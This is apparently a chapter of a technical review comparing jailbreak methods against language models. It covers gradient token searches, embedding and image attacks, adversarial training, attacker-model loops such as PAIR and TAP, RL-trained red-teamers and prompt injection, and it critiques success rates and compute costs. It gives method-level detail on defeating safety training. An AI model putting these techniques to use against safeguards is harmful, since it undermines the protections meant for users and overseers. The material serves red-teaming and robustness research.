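PGD takes 94 times as many steps per second as GCG, mostly because each step needs fewer passes. GCG ran with only 256 candidates here because of limited memory, so each of its steps takes about as much compute as 259 forward passes, compared with four for PGD. Over the 60 seconds, PGD therefore did the equivalent of about 6,800 forward passes and GCG about 4,700. Each PGD step also adjusts all the tokens, while a GCG step changes only one.

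GBDA's steps take as little compute as PGD's, so something else must explain its lower score. PGD may do better because its simplex projection sets some token weights to zero. On an example request to Falcon 7B Instruct, another open chatbot, PGD narrowed the options from about 65,000 tokens to about 10 per position. For 20 positions, that reduces the number of possible texts from about 10⁹⁶ to 10²⁰. This count comes from a single request, and rounding a mixture of ten tokens still discards nine of them.

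Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on 25 requests in parallel and divided the total time by 25, so the "60 seconds" come from a batch that ran for 25 minutes. The divided time is a fair measure for a researcher who tests hundreds of requests, but an attacker with one request would wait somewhere between 1 and 25 minutes for the same number of steps, depending on how well the GPU handles a small batch. GCG, by contrast, already fills the GPU with candidates for one request.

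The gap between 87% and 83% is only four requests in a hundred. The researchers chose PGD's settings by trying 128 combinations on 50 of the requests, on Vicuna itself. They tried 256 combinations for GBDA, which still did badly. They counted successes by pattern matching, so any answer without typical refusal phrases counted as a success, even if it was harmless or meaningless.

Vicuna's weak defences are probably the biggest problem. GCG reached 83% after about 18 steps, when it could have replaced at most 18 of its 20 starting tokens. Results on a model this easy to attack can show that PGD beats GBDA, but they are little help in judging which attack is better at finding hard-to-find suffixes.

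### Tests on other models

In 2025, Geisler and colleagues ran GCG and PGD on 200 requests from HarmBench and used an automatic judge to score the answers. GCG ran for its usual 500 steps with 512 candidates, and PGD ran for 5,000 steps.

| Success rate | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% |

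By the same count of passes, PGD used about a thirteenth of GCG's compute, so its near-ties with GCG on Vicuna and the smaller Gemma are good results. PGD did better than GCG on Llama 3, perhaps partly because its feasible set was larger. It controlled 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it, while GCG controlled 20. On Llama 2, PGD had the same advantage but succeeded about half as often as GCG.

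A second experiment in the same paper suggests that PGD's search was the obstacle on Llama 2. The experiment replaced the token-forcing loss with one based on a judge model's scores of the chatbot's actual answers. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate rose from 32% to 56%, while PGD's rose only from 17% to 22%. On Llama 3, where PGD had already been working, the new loss raised PGD's success rate from 57% to 69%.

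The new loss also reduced PGD's speed advantage, because the attack has to generate answers before it can score them. In one comparison, a PGD step took 33 times as long as before and a GCG step 9 times as long. GCG can use the same generated answers to evaluate hundreds of candidates, whereas PGD uses them for a single update.

Biswas and colleagues independently tested PGD on five open chatbots, using 50 requests from each of four public sets. They had to write their own version because Geisler and colleagues hadn't released their code. The table uses the stricter of Biswas and colleagues' two thresholds for a harmful answer. Its last column gives results for an attack that optimises embeddings without limits and rounds them to the nearest tokens at the end.

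| Success rate | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient | Rounded embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 21.0% | 18.5% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 45.0% | 38.5% | 54.5% | 24.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 45.5% | 19.0% | 47.0% | 13.0% |
| MPT 7B | 42.0% | 22.5% | 39.0% | 17.0% |

PGD does worse than GCG on every model here, and with the looser threshold it leads only on Vicuna. The comparison may be unfair to PGD, because Biswas and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, although one GCG step takes over a hundred times as much computation as one PGD step. They also set PGD's step size to 0.01, while Geisler and colleagues used 0.11 in 2025. With Adam, each step moves an entry by roughly the step size, so a token would need about 100 steps to go from no weight to full weight, instead of about 9.

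They also report that the relaxation error stayed large despite the entropy projection. If their version followed the comparison as printed, the projection would have made the rows more mixed, which could explain some of the error.

Exponentiated gradient descent beats GCG on four of the five models and takes much less running time. The lead on Falcon is three requests out of 200, and the method's developers ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. Rounding the unconstrained embeddings gave the lowest score on every model. The table doesn't include results without an attack, and some of these models may have answered a fair number of the requests anyway.

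All the chatbots in these two studies date from 2023 or 2024. In 2026, *Claudini* tested a newer target, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attacker tried to make it label a harmful request as safe. The paper compared 33 published methods, including GBDA and PGD, giving each the same number of FLOPs. I-GCG, which swaps real tokens, did best, with a success rate of 47.5%.

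## Attacking one model through text, embeddings and images

PGD on token mixtures loses much of its progress when it rounds to real tokens. An attacker who could feed the model continuous inputs wouldn't have to round, and should do much better if discreteness is the main obstacle. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They attacked Vicuna through text, then attacked models that combine Vicuna with an image encoder.

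### Pixels and text against the same weights

An image-reading model of this kind runs the picture through a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors. A connector then converts those vectors into the same form as token embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's text. Every operation from pixel to output is continuous, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

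Carlini and colleagues attacked Mini GPT-4, whose developers froze Vicuna's weights and trained only part of the connection between the image encoder and Vicuna. This allows a clean comparison of text and image attacks on the same language model. They also attacked LLaVA, whose developers fine-tuned Vicuna, so its weights differ slightly from the original.

The attacker's goal was to make the model produce a toxic phrase in the middle of an innocent conversation. In the text attacks, the phrase was one to three tokens long, and the attacker controlled 30 tokens of the user's message, before or after the question. Carlini and colleagues tried GBDA and ARCA, a token-swap search that refines AutoPrompt.

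| Success rate | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues ran PGD for up to 500 steps, starting from an image of random noise. The limit on changes to the image was too large to constrain the attack. PGD succeeded every time on all four models, including two versions of Mini GPT-4. Five hundred gradients take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, under 1% of a full GCG run. The changes were small, with an average Euclidean distance from the starting image of 2.5 to 3.9 for three of the models and 0.86 for LLaVA. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, although its average distance is only three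 to five times smaller.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the 0–8% success rates on Vicuna reflected weak searches rather than effective safety training, partly because a brute-force test had shown that the searches missed solutions that exist. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. A month later, GCG made Vicuna produce the exact target string in 88% of cases, with longer targets and fewer free tokens than the earlier attacks. The conversations before the attack differed between the two studies, but Vicuna was clearly not robust to text attacks.

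The image channel may have a second advantage, unrelated to gradients. Vicuna is a text model, so its safety training can't have covered pictures. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested this kind of gap on recent commercial models without gradient search. One of their attacks writes the request in a cipher of visual symbols and includes a key for decoding it. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. Some of the difference between 8% and 100% in the 2023 experiment could come from the same gap in training, but that experiment can't separate the two causes.

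Later image attacks use one picture for many requests. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised an image to make the model begin its answer to any request with an agreeable phrase. The attack reached success rates of up to 93% on some models, well above those of universal text prompts.

### Changing the embeddings directly

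An attacker with the weights on their own machine can put any vectors in place of a suffix, so they don't need an image to reach the embeddings. Zou and colleagues mention in passing that they found building such attacks "a relatively trivial process".

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) measured how easy it is to attack a model through its embeddings. They kept the model's weights frozen, left the request unchanged and added between 1 and 20 free embeddings after it. The attack is signed gradient descent, or PGD without the projection. Each step changes all the free embeddings at once, and nothing limits the total change.

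The model began its answer with the target text after nine steps on average. Nine forward and backward passes take about as much compute as 27 forward passes, while a full GCG run takes the equivalent of 257,500. This difference is consistent with Schwinn and colleagues' claim of a speed-up of four orders of magnitude. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests on Llama 2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, and on at least 99.4% on Vicuna.

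Those rates are cumulative, meaning a request counts as broken if any answer generated during the optimisation contained no refusal phrase. In one setting on Llama 2, the first answer that opened with the target text succeeded 68.5% of the time, and retries raised this to 100%.

Embedding attacks also use fewer computing resources than removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of embeddings on 130 harmful requests and tested it on the remaining 390. After 30 steps it matched the 88.8% that 50 steps of fine-tuning achieved, and after 90 steps it reached 93.6%. It used a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did.

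They also used the attack to check whether a version of Llama 2, which another team had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, had really forgotten them. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered one 3.6%. With an embedding attack, the altered model answered up to 30.9% correctly. However, randomly sampling 100 answers per question without an attack reached 27.8%, so most of the recovered knowledge was available by asking repeatedly.

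Using more embeddings sometimes made the attack less successful. The best Harry Potter attack scored 30.9% with one free embedding and 25.5% with twenty. On Vicuna, the success rate of a shared attack fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of embeddings grew. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the attack used the extra freedom to force the opening words rather than to get a useful answer.

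### A bracket around the best text

Every token has an embedding, so every text of 20 tokens is also a sequence of 20 vectors. Most sequences of 20 vectors aren't texts. For a fixed model, target and number of positions, this gives two inequalities:

lowest loss of any embeddings ≤ lowest loss of any text ≤ loss of the best text found

An evaluator wants to know the middle quantity, the loss of the best possible text attack. A text search gives only the quantity on the right, which understates what a text attacker could do. An embedding attack searches for the quantity on the left, which overstates it. In the earlier example with tea at 0, milk at 0.5 and coffee at 1, the best embedding has a loss of 0, the best token (milk) has a loss of 0.1, and the token that rounding picked (tea) has a loss of 1.6. The outer values, 0 and 1.6, bound the best token's loss but don't show that it is close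 to 0.

An embedding search can also stop too early, so the value it gives for the left end of the inequalities may lie above the true minimum. Starting the search from the best text found, and keeping the best point it reaches, guarantees a loss no higher than that text's. The inequalities apply to the loss, not the success rate, and the Harry Potter results show that more freedom can lower the loss while giving worse answers.

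Llama 2 turned out to be almost as vulnerable to text attacks as to embedding attacks. Functional homotopy found working texts for 99.5% of requests, including many that GCG had failed on, while embedding attacks achieve close to 100%. (The two studies used different requests and judges.) One would expect a larger gap, because twenty embeddings in a model like Llama 2 7B contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, while a text attacker makes only twenty choices from a list. An evaluator who relied on the embedding attack would have estimated the model's vulnerability to text more accurately than one who relied on GCG.

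The embedding result still isn't a good estimate for other models, because an attack that succeeds on nearly everything gives nearly the same upper limit for a weak model and a strong one, so it can't rank them.

Rounding a successful embedding attack to text does not replace a search over text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes attack vectors that stop working when they are replaced with the nearest tokens, and the loss rises sharply. The paper also reports tests of points along a path between two successful attacks, and every point failed after rounding. The distance to the nearest tokens was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate. These results rule out only the texts reached by rounding, so a working text could still exist elsewhere.

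A successful image attack on a model like MiniGPT-4 is equally weak evidence that a text attack would work, because the connecting part also produces embeddings that needn't match any tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore used their image results only to support a conjecture about text.

### Who can alter embeddings

In practice, an attacker can insert embeddings only into open-weight models. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a vector made for one model is also useless on another, because each has its own embedding space. They argued that the threat is still real, since a person who wants to produce malicious text in bulk can do it on a downloaded model without using a hosted chatbot. That person could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning, so embedding attacks do more to make misuse easier than to make new kinds of misuse possible.

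Users of a hosted chatbot that accepts images can influence its embeddings indirectly, but a gradient attack still needs the weights of that model or a similar one. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares image attacks that an ordinary user could carry out, so it treats gradient attacks only as upper-bound references.

### Models that turn images into tokens

Some newer models convert pictures into tokens from a fixed list, as they do with text, which brings back a discrete step between the attacker and the loss. In Chameleon, an open model from Meta, an encoder turns a picture into 1,024 vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in its list. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change which entries are nearest, so the gradient through the quantiser is zero almost everywhere.

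*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) replaces the quantiser with a small trained network called a tokenizer shortcut. One version maps each encoder vector straight to an embedding, and the other maps it to a mixture of tokens. Both are continuous, so the attacker can compute a gradient for the pixels and run 500 steps of signed gradient descent.

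The network for mixtures learned its task so well that it put almost all the weight on one token. This left almost no gradient for the others, as happens in defensive distillation. Dividing the network's scores by a temperature of 6 spread the weight out and raised the success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%. At a temperature of 8, the rate fell to 46.8%. Rando and colleagues seem to have chosen the temperature using the same 80 requests on which they report results, which probably inflates the success rate.

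| Success rate on Chameleon-7B | Shortcut in place | Real quantiser restored |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, mixture shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

GCG with 20 tokens scored 63.8% on the same requests, compared with 2.5% for no attack. Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks beat text attacks and take a third of the compute. They count about 400,000 token operations for a successful image and 1,060,000 for a successful GCG run. The count leaves out the request and the target text, which GCG must process for many candidates, so a full count would probably favour images even more.

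However, the claim about success rates holds only with the shortcut in place, and an attacker who can replace part of the model could insert embeddings directly. On the model as its users run it, images succeeded on 38 of the 80 requests and GCG on 51. Success with the embedding shortcut fell to zero because the images had come to depend on vectors that the real quantiser never produces, which is a relaxation gap in another setting. The mixtures stay closer to real tokens, which is probably why they kept most of their success.

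None of the images that Rando and colleagues optimised on Chameleon-7B worked on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, the images scored 10.0%, against 8.8% with no attack, while one of the GCG suffixes reached 41.3%. So a channel with better gradients doesn't necessarily give attacks that transfer to other models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an image designed to transfer. It attributes the limited transfer of text attacks to the discrete token space and short suffixes, which is hard to reconcile with the LLaVA result.

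Quantisers gave little protection in a more recent test on ordinary image tasks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) searched for a small change to the picture that moves the encoder's vectors, just before quantisation, as far as possible from their original values. This attack takes little compute because it never runs the larger model behind the tokeniser.

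They also ran AutoAttack on the whole classifier, using a smooth substitute for the quantiser in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done against thermometer encoding. With changes to the picture limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255, the average accuracy of a classifier based on the UniTok tokeniser fell from 84.1% to 0.0%. Adversarial training of the encoder raised accuracy under attack to 65.1% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 77.8%.

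An image tokeniser is a weaker barrier than a text tokeniser because the attacker still controls a continuous input, the pixels. Small changes to them add up until a vector maps to a different entry in the tokeniser's list. The damage may depend more on how far the vectors move than on how many tokens change. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares two attacks that changed nearly the same share of tokens. One moved the encoder's vectors about twice as far as the other, and only that one ruined a classifier that reads the tokens. Presumably nearby entries in the list often describe similar pieces of picture, which would also make a smooth substitute for the lookup a fair guide. A text attacker has no continuous input to adjust, and neighbouring tokens can have opposite meanings.

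### Training on embeddings to resist text

A model that resisted every possible sequence of embeddings would also resist every text. Nobody knows how to train such a model, but adversarial training against limited embedding attacks takes far less compute than training against GCG. The earlier method R2D2 runs a shortened GCG during training and needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use 10 of each. They report that their method reduces total training compute by a factor of 299.

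For each harmful request, the method takes ten gradient steps on the request's embeddings, looking for a small change that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the model's weights to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when that change is applied. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The other, CAPO, instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

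The training covers only a small region around each request, because it limits the change to each token's embedding to 5% to 10% of the length of an average embedding. A region of that size probably contains no other text. Measurements on other models support this. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) rounded slightly altered embeddings to the nearest tokens and got the original text back every time. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that the distance between even the two closest tokens was 30 times the size of the changes it studied. A model trained this way has therefore not trained on any input that a user could type, and its resistance to added tokens is an extrapolation.

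The extrapolation worked fairly well when Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with GCG, AutoDAN (a genetic search) and PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the request). On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. No attack succeeded on Phi-3-mini after CAPO, but PAIR still did well against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B after CAT. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the embedding attacks did not make it more robust, so the improvement came from the attacks.

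The test used only 40 requests, and zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The models also had a weakness that a token search wouldn't reveal. In informal chats, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both their own CAT and CAPO models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, even harmless ones like "Tell me a story", and to answer requests that began with "Could you please", even harmful ones. The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands than the R2D2 model, but part of their measured robustness may still come from reacting to the grammar of the test requests.

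Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding loss as a proxy that takes less compute. If the correlation held in general, evaluators could avoid much of the computation token search requires. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give at that correlation, and all of them are variants of one small Gemma model. The correlation may well hold within that family, but it doesn't show that embedding attacks would rank unrelated models correctly.

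*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for why the training carries over to text. It proves that, in a simplified model called a linear transformer, an upper bound on the error under token attacks shrinks as the training allows larger changes to the embeddings. But chatbots aren't linear, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger changes also make a model less useful, so a developer can't use the bound to decide how large the changes should be.

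More recent training methods bring back some token attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines them with continuous attacks on embeddings, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an improvement on purely continuous training with a similar running time. This suggests that training on small embedding changes alone doesn't prepare a model for every text attack.

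## Language models that propose rewrites in place of gradients

An attacker who computes a gradient over text has to convert it into real tokens, and most of the difficulties described so far come from that conversion. The attacker can avoid this step by using a second language model to write the prompts, because the model's output is already text. The attacker generates a candidate prompt with this model, sends it to the target, checks the answer and generates another. The search needs no gradient, no rounding and no access to the target's weights.

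### How PAIR searches

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model reads its instructions, the goal and the record of earlier attempts, and writes a complete new prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempt.
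3. A judge, usually another language model, marks the answer as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, the answer and the score go into the attacker model's record, and the loop starts again.

PAIR runs 30 of these loops in parallel for at most three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per request. Each loop's record holds at most two earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues also tried up to twelve rounds and found that most successes came in the first or second round. Beyond 50 rounds, the results got worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself. PAIR relies more on many fresh starts than on long refinement, much as BOSS did better with several short GCG runs than with one long one.

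In one test, success on Vicuna 13B fell from 93% to 87% when the attacker model was no longer told to assess its last attempt before writing the next. But elsewhere the paper reports 88% for what seem to be the same default settings as the 93% run, so the drop could be noise.

### The attacker model as a proposal distribution

A search method's proposal distribution gives the probability of each possible next candidate. GCG's is simple. From a given suffix, it can reach about 5,120 shortlisted swaps with equal probability, and every other text has probability zero. In PAIR, the distribution comes from the attacker model. If h is the record of earlier attempts and q(x | h) is the probability that the attacker model writes the prompt x, the chance that one proposal succeeds is

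p = Σₓ q(x | h) · s(x)

where s(x) is the chance that the target's answer to x counts as a success. The attacker can't compute this sum, but each proposal is a draw from it.

A language model can change every token in one proposal. Because it has learned which words go together, it can go straight from "Los Angeles" to "New York", the change that blocked a single-swap search.

For the same reason, the model almost never generates text unlike its training text. Suppose it gives each token of an ordinary 20-token sentence a probability of 0.2, and each token of a string of unrelated word pieces a probability of one in a million. The sentence then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ and the string 10⁻¹²⁰. Even together, the roughly 10⁹⁰ such strings have a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Chao and colleagues also used a common sampling setting that, at each token, keeps only the most likely options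 covering 90% of the probability, so some texts have a probability of exactly zero.

How much a larger budget helps depends on p. If the proposals are independent, the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives these chances of at least one success.

| Chance per proposal | 20 tries | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 63% |
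| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

p varies from one request to the next. If it is 2% for half of the requests and zero for the other half, the average is 1%, but 100 tries per request succeed on only 43% of them, and more tries can't raise that above 50%. An evaluator who sees the success rate level off might conclude that the target resists the remaining requests, when the attacker model never writes the prompts that would work.

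Llama 2 7B Chat is probably an example of this. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests to that model, although the results of functional homotopy suggest that texts that work exist for nearly all of them.

### Branching and pruning

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) turned PAIR's separate loops into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every prompt still in play, and an evaluator model removes variants that no longer match the attacker's goal. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts advance to the next round. The search ends at the first success or after ten rounds, by which point it has sent the target about 340 queries if the evaluator removed nothing.

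The attack needs a check for drift because a rewrite can get the model to comply by asking for something else. If the goal is a poem containing the word "purple", the model will comply with a prompt for a poem about lavender, but the poem may not contain the word. GCG avoids this problem by leaving the request unchanged.

On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Without branching, TAP's success rate fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that version 40 times and counted a request as broken if any repetition worked. Without the drift check, the rate was 72% and the search took an average of 55.4 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out every on-topic prompt.

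### Success and cost beside GCG

Both papers list GCG's results on the two open models they attacked. The figures in brackets are queries to the target model per request, except for PAIR in the first study, where they are per success.

| | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | 56% (256,000) | 88% (10.0) | not tested |
| Chao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 2% (256,000) | 4% (56.0) | not tested |
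| Mehrotra and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | 98% (256,000) | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 54% (256,000) | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

GCG scores 2% on Llama 2 in the latest version of the PAIR paper and 54% in the paper by Mehrotra and colleagues, who copied their GCG figures from an earlier version of the PAIR paper. The two versions used different requests and judges, and the stricter judge in the later one probably explains part of the gap. The 54% is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues measured. If 54% is the better estimate, gradient search found working suffixes on Llama 2 for about half the requests, while both rewriting searches succeeded on almost none. On Vicuna, rewriting does as well as GCG or better.

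Query counts exaggerate how much more computation GCG needs than PAIR. On Vicuna, GCG used 25,600 times as many queries. But a GCG query is one forward pass over a short text, while in PAIR the target writes up to 150 tokens, and the attacker model and the judge also have to run. Chao and colleagues timed PAIR at 34 seconds per request and GCG at 1.8 hours, a ratio of about 190. PAIR ran through paid interfaces and cost about $0.03 per request, so most of the computation ran on other companies' hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared FLOPs on a different model and found that rewriting took about a tenth of GCG's computation to reach 50% success.

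PAIR's prompts also carried over better to most other models. Of those that worked on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, at 57% to PAIR's 52%.

### What the judge's errors do to the search

GCG can rank candidates by an exact loss, but PAIR has only the judge's verdict to go by. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 answers, about half of which were real successes.

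| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures marked as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as the judge because they considered false successes a more serious error than missed ones. When the judge misses a success, the search continues past a prompt that worked. If each proposal has a 1% chance of succeeding and the judge recognises 53% of successes, the chance of a recognised success is 0.53% per proposal. Over 100 independent proposals, the chance of at least one recognised success is 41%, compared with 63% if the judge recognised every success.

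A false success ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work. On Claude 2.1, the judge passed none of roughly 9,000 answers. If every failed answer had a 7% chance of passing, 90 tries would produce at least one false success 99.9% of the time, and PAIR would appear to beat every model. The judge evidently classifies plain refusals correctly, and the 7% must come from less clear-cut answers like those in the test set.

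A better judge may not lead to better proposals. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changed only the judge inside the loop. A separate classifier then scored all 25 proposals for each request. The share of requests with at least one successful proposal hardly changed from judge to judge, but when only the judge's top-ranked proposal counted, stronger judges did better. The judge therefore helps pick the best prompt but seems to add little to what the attacker model writes next, so an evaluator can leave the careful judging until the search is over.

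### Generators trained on GCG's successes

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to propose text that an ordinary model would almost never write. *AmpleGCG* describes a generator trained to write GCG-style suffixes. Its developers ran GCG on 445 requests, tested every candidate from the search instead of only the one with the lowest loss, and kept those that worked. They then trained a copy of Llama 2 7B to produce a suffix when given a request. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a later version, the training data contained 200 successful suffixes for each of the 318 requests on which the search had broken both Llama 2 and Vicuna.

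The developers tested it on 100 new requests with Llama 2 7B Chat as the target. An attack counted as successful if any of its suffixes worked.

| | Success rate | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one search per request | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, 257 suffixes saved from one shared search | 94% | 6 hours |
| Generator, 50 suffixes per request | 83% | 50 seconds |
| Generator, 200 suffixes per request | 99% | 6 minutes |

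The 1% is an unfair baseline because the developers chose 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate GCG searches had already failed. The generator still succeeded on nearly all of them. The shared search came much closer to the generator's result, reaching 94% in six hours without any training.

The times in the table also exclude the time spent building the generator. GCG takes 122 hours per 100 requests on Llama 2, so running it on the 445 requests took about 540 hours on that model alone. That adds 5.4 hours per request when spread over the 100 test requests, compared with 1.2 hours for an ordinary GCG run, but only about three minutes per request when spread over 10,000. The generator saves time over separate GCG searches only for an attacker with more than about 445 requests.

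### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no ready-made successes. The attacker model writes prompts, receives a score for each, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. *Learning to Inject* (2026) states the aim as choosing the weights θ that maximise

E[R(x)], with x drawn from π_θ(· | g, c)

where π_θ is the attacker model, g the goal, c the context and R the reward. The paper covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email. Its reward depends on whether the agent carried out the planted instruction and whether it still finished the user's task. An outside attacker can often observe the first but usually not the second.

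The attacker model can only learn from prompts it writes. The method in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) runs 32 sessions for each test case, and within each session the model revises its prompt after seeing the reply and a score. The method then updates the model's weights using GRPO, an algorithm that compares the sessions in a group with each other, so the model learns nothing from a group if all 32 sessions get the same score. If each session has a 1% chance of success, 28% of groups contain a success, but at a 0.01% chance only 0.3% do. Graded scores help because they distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal.

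Training makes successful prompts more likely, so it can also narrow the range of prompts the model writes. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) compares training curves for one attacker with and without a warm-up phase of exploration. The version without the warm-up became efficient but wrote less varied prompts. A narrow attacker can score well on the targets it trained on but have almost no chance against a model that resists its one approach.

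Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) met the same problem at a far larger scale in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red, an OpenAI attacker that started from the weights of GPT-5.5, trained against defending models that were learning at the same time. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies. Training against several defenders that resisted different attacks encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work on the others.

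Their results on search depth differ from PAIR's. They gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries and compared independent attempts with sequential ones, where the model saw the outcome of each attempt before writing the next. Sequential attempts did better, by a margin that grew with the number of queries. This attacker was much newer than Mixtral, which most of the PAIR experiments used, and it could edit its drafts in files and run code. These advantages probably made it better at using a long record of earlier attempts.

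OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. That much compute would not be worthwhile for attacking only a few hundred requests, but OpenAI uses the attacks to train its own models. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which was trained on those attacks.

Others try to reduce the resources needed for training. The attacker in *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains against a safety classifier instead of the chatbot it will later attack. The hypothesis is that prompts that fool the classifier will also work on the chatbot. *Red-TTT* (2026) updates the attacker's weights during the attack itself. To test whether any gain comes from learning or only from extra tries, it includes a control with the same attacker model, instructions and query budget but frozen weights.

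### Diffusion models that fill in the prompt

Most language models write from left to right, so they are poorly suited to replacing a word in the middle of a text. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. An attacker can give the model the reply they want and have it fill in a prompt that might have led to that reply. If the reply is "Paris is the capital of France", the model might fill in a question about French cities.

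*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced this method, called Inpainting. It samples prompts x from p(x | y), where y is the fixed reply. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

so a prompt has to be plausible text as well as likely to produce the reply. Suppose a fluent prompt has p(x) = 10⁻¹⁴ and a 1% chance of producing the reply, while a string of unrelated tokens has p(x) = 10⁻¹²⁰ and a 90% chance. The model will practically always write the fluent prompt. The paper derives a guarantee that a few samples are enough, provided that the diffusion model and the target behave similarly. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, points out a likely exception. Developers usually filter harmful text out of training data, so the model's guesses about prompts for harmful replies may be unreliable. Guiding the sampling with the target's own scores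 can help, but *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) notes that this adds a lot of compute.

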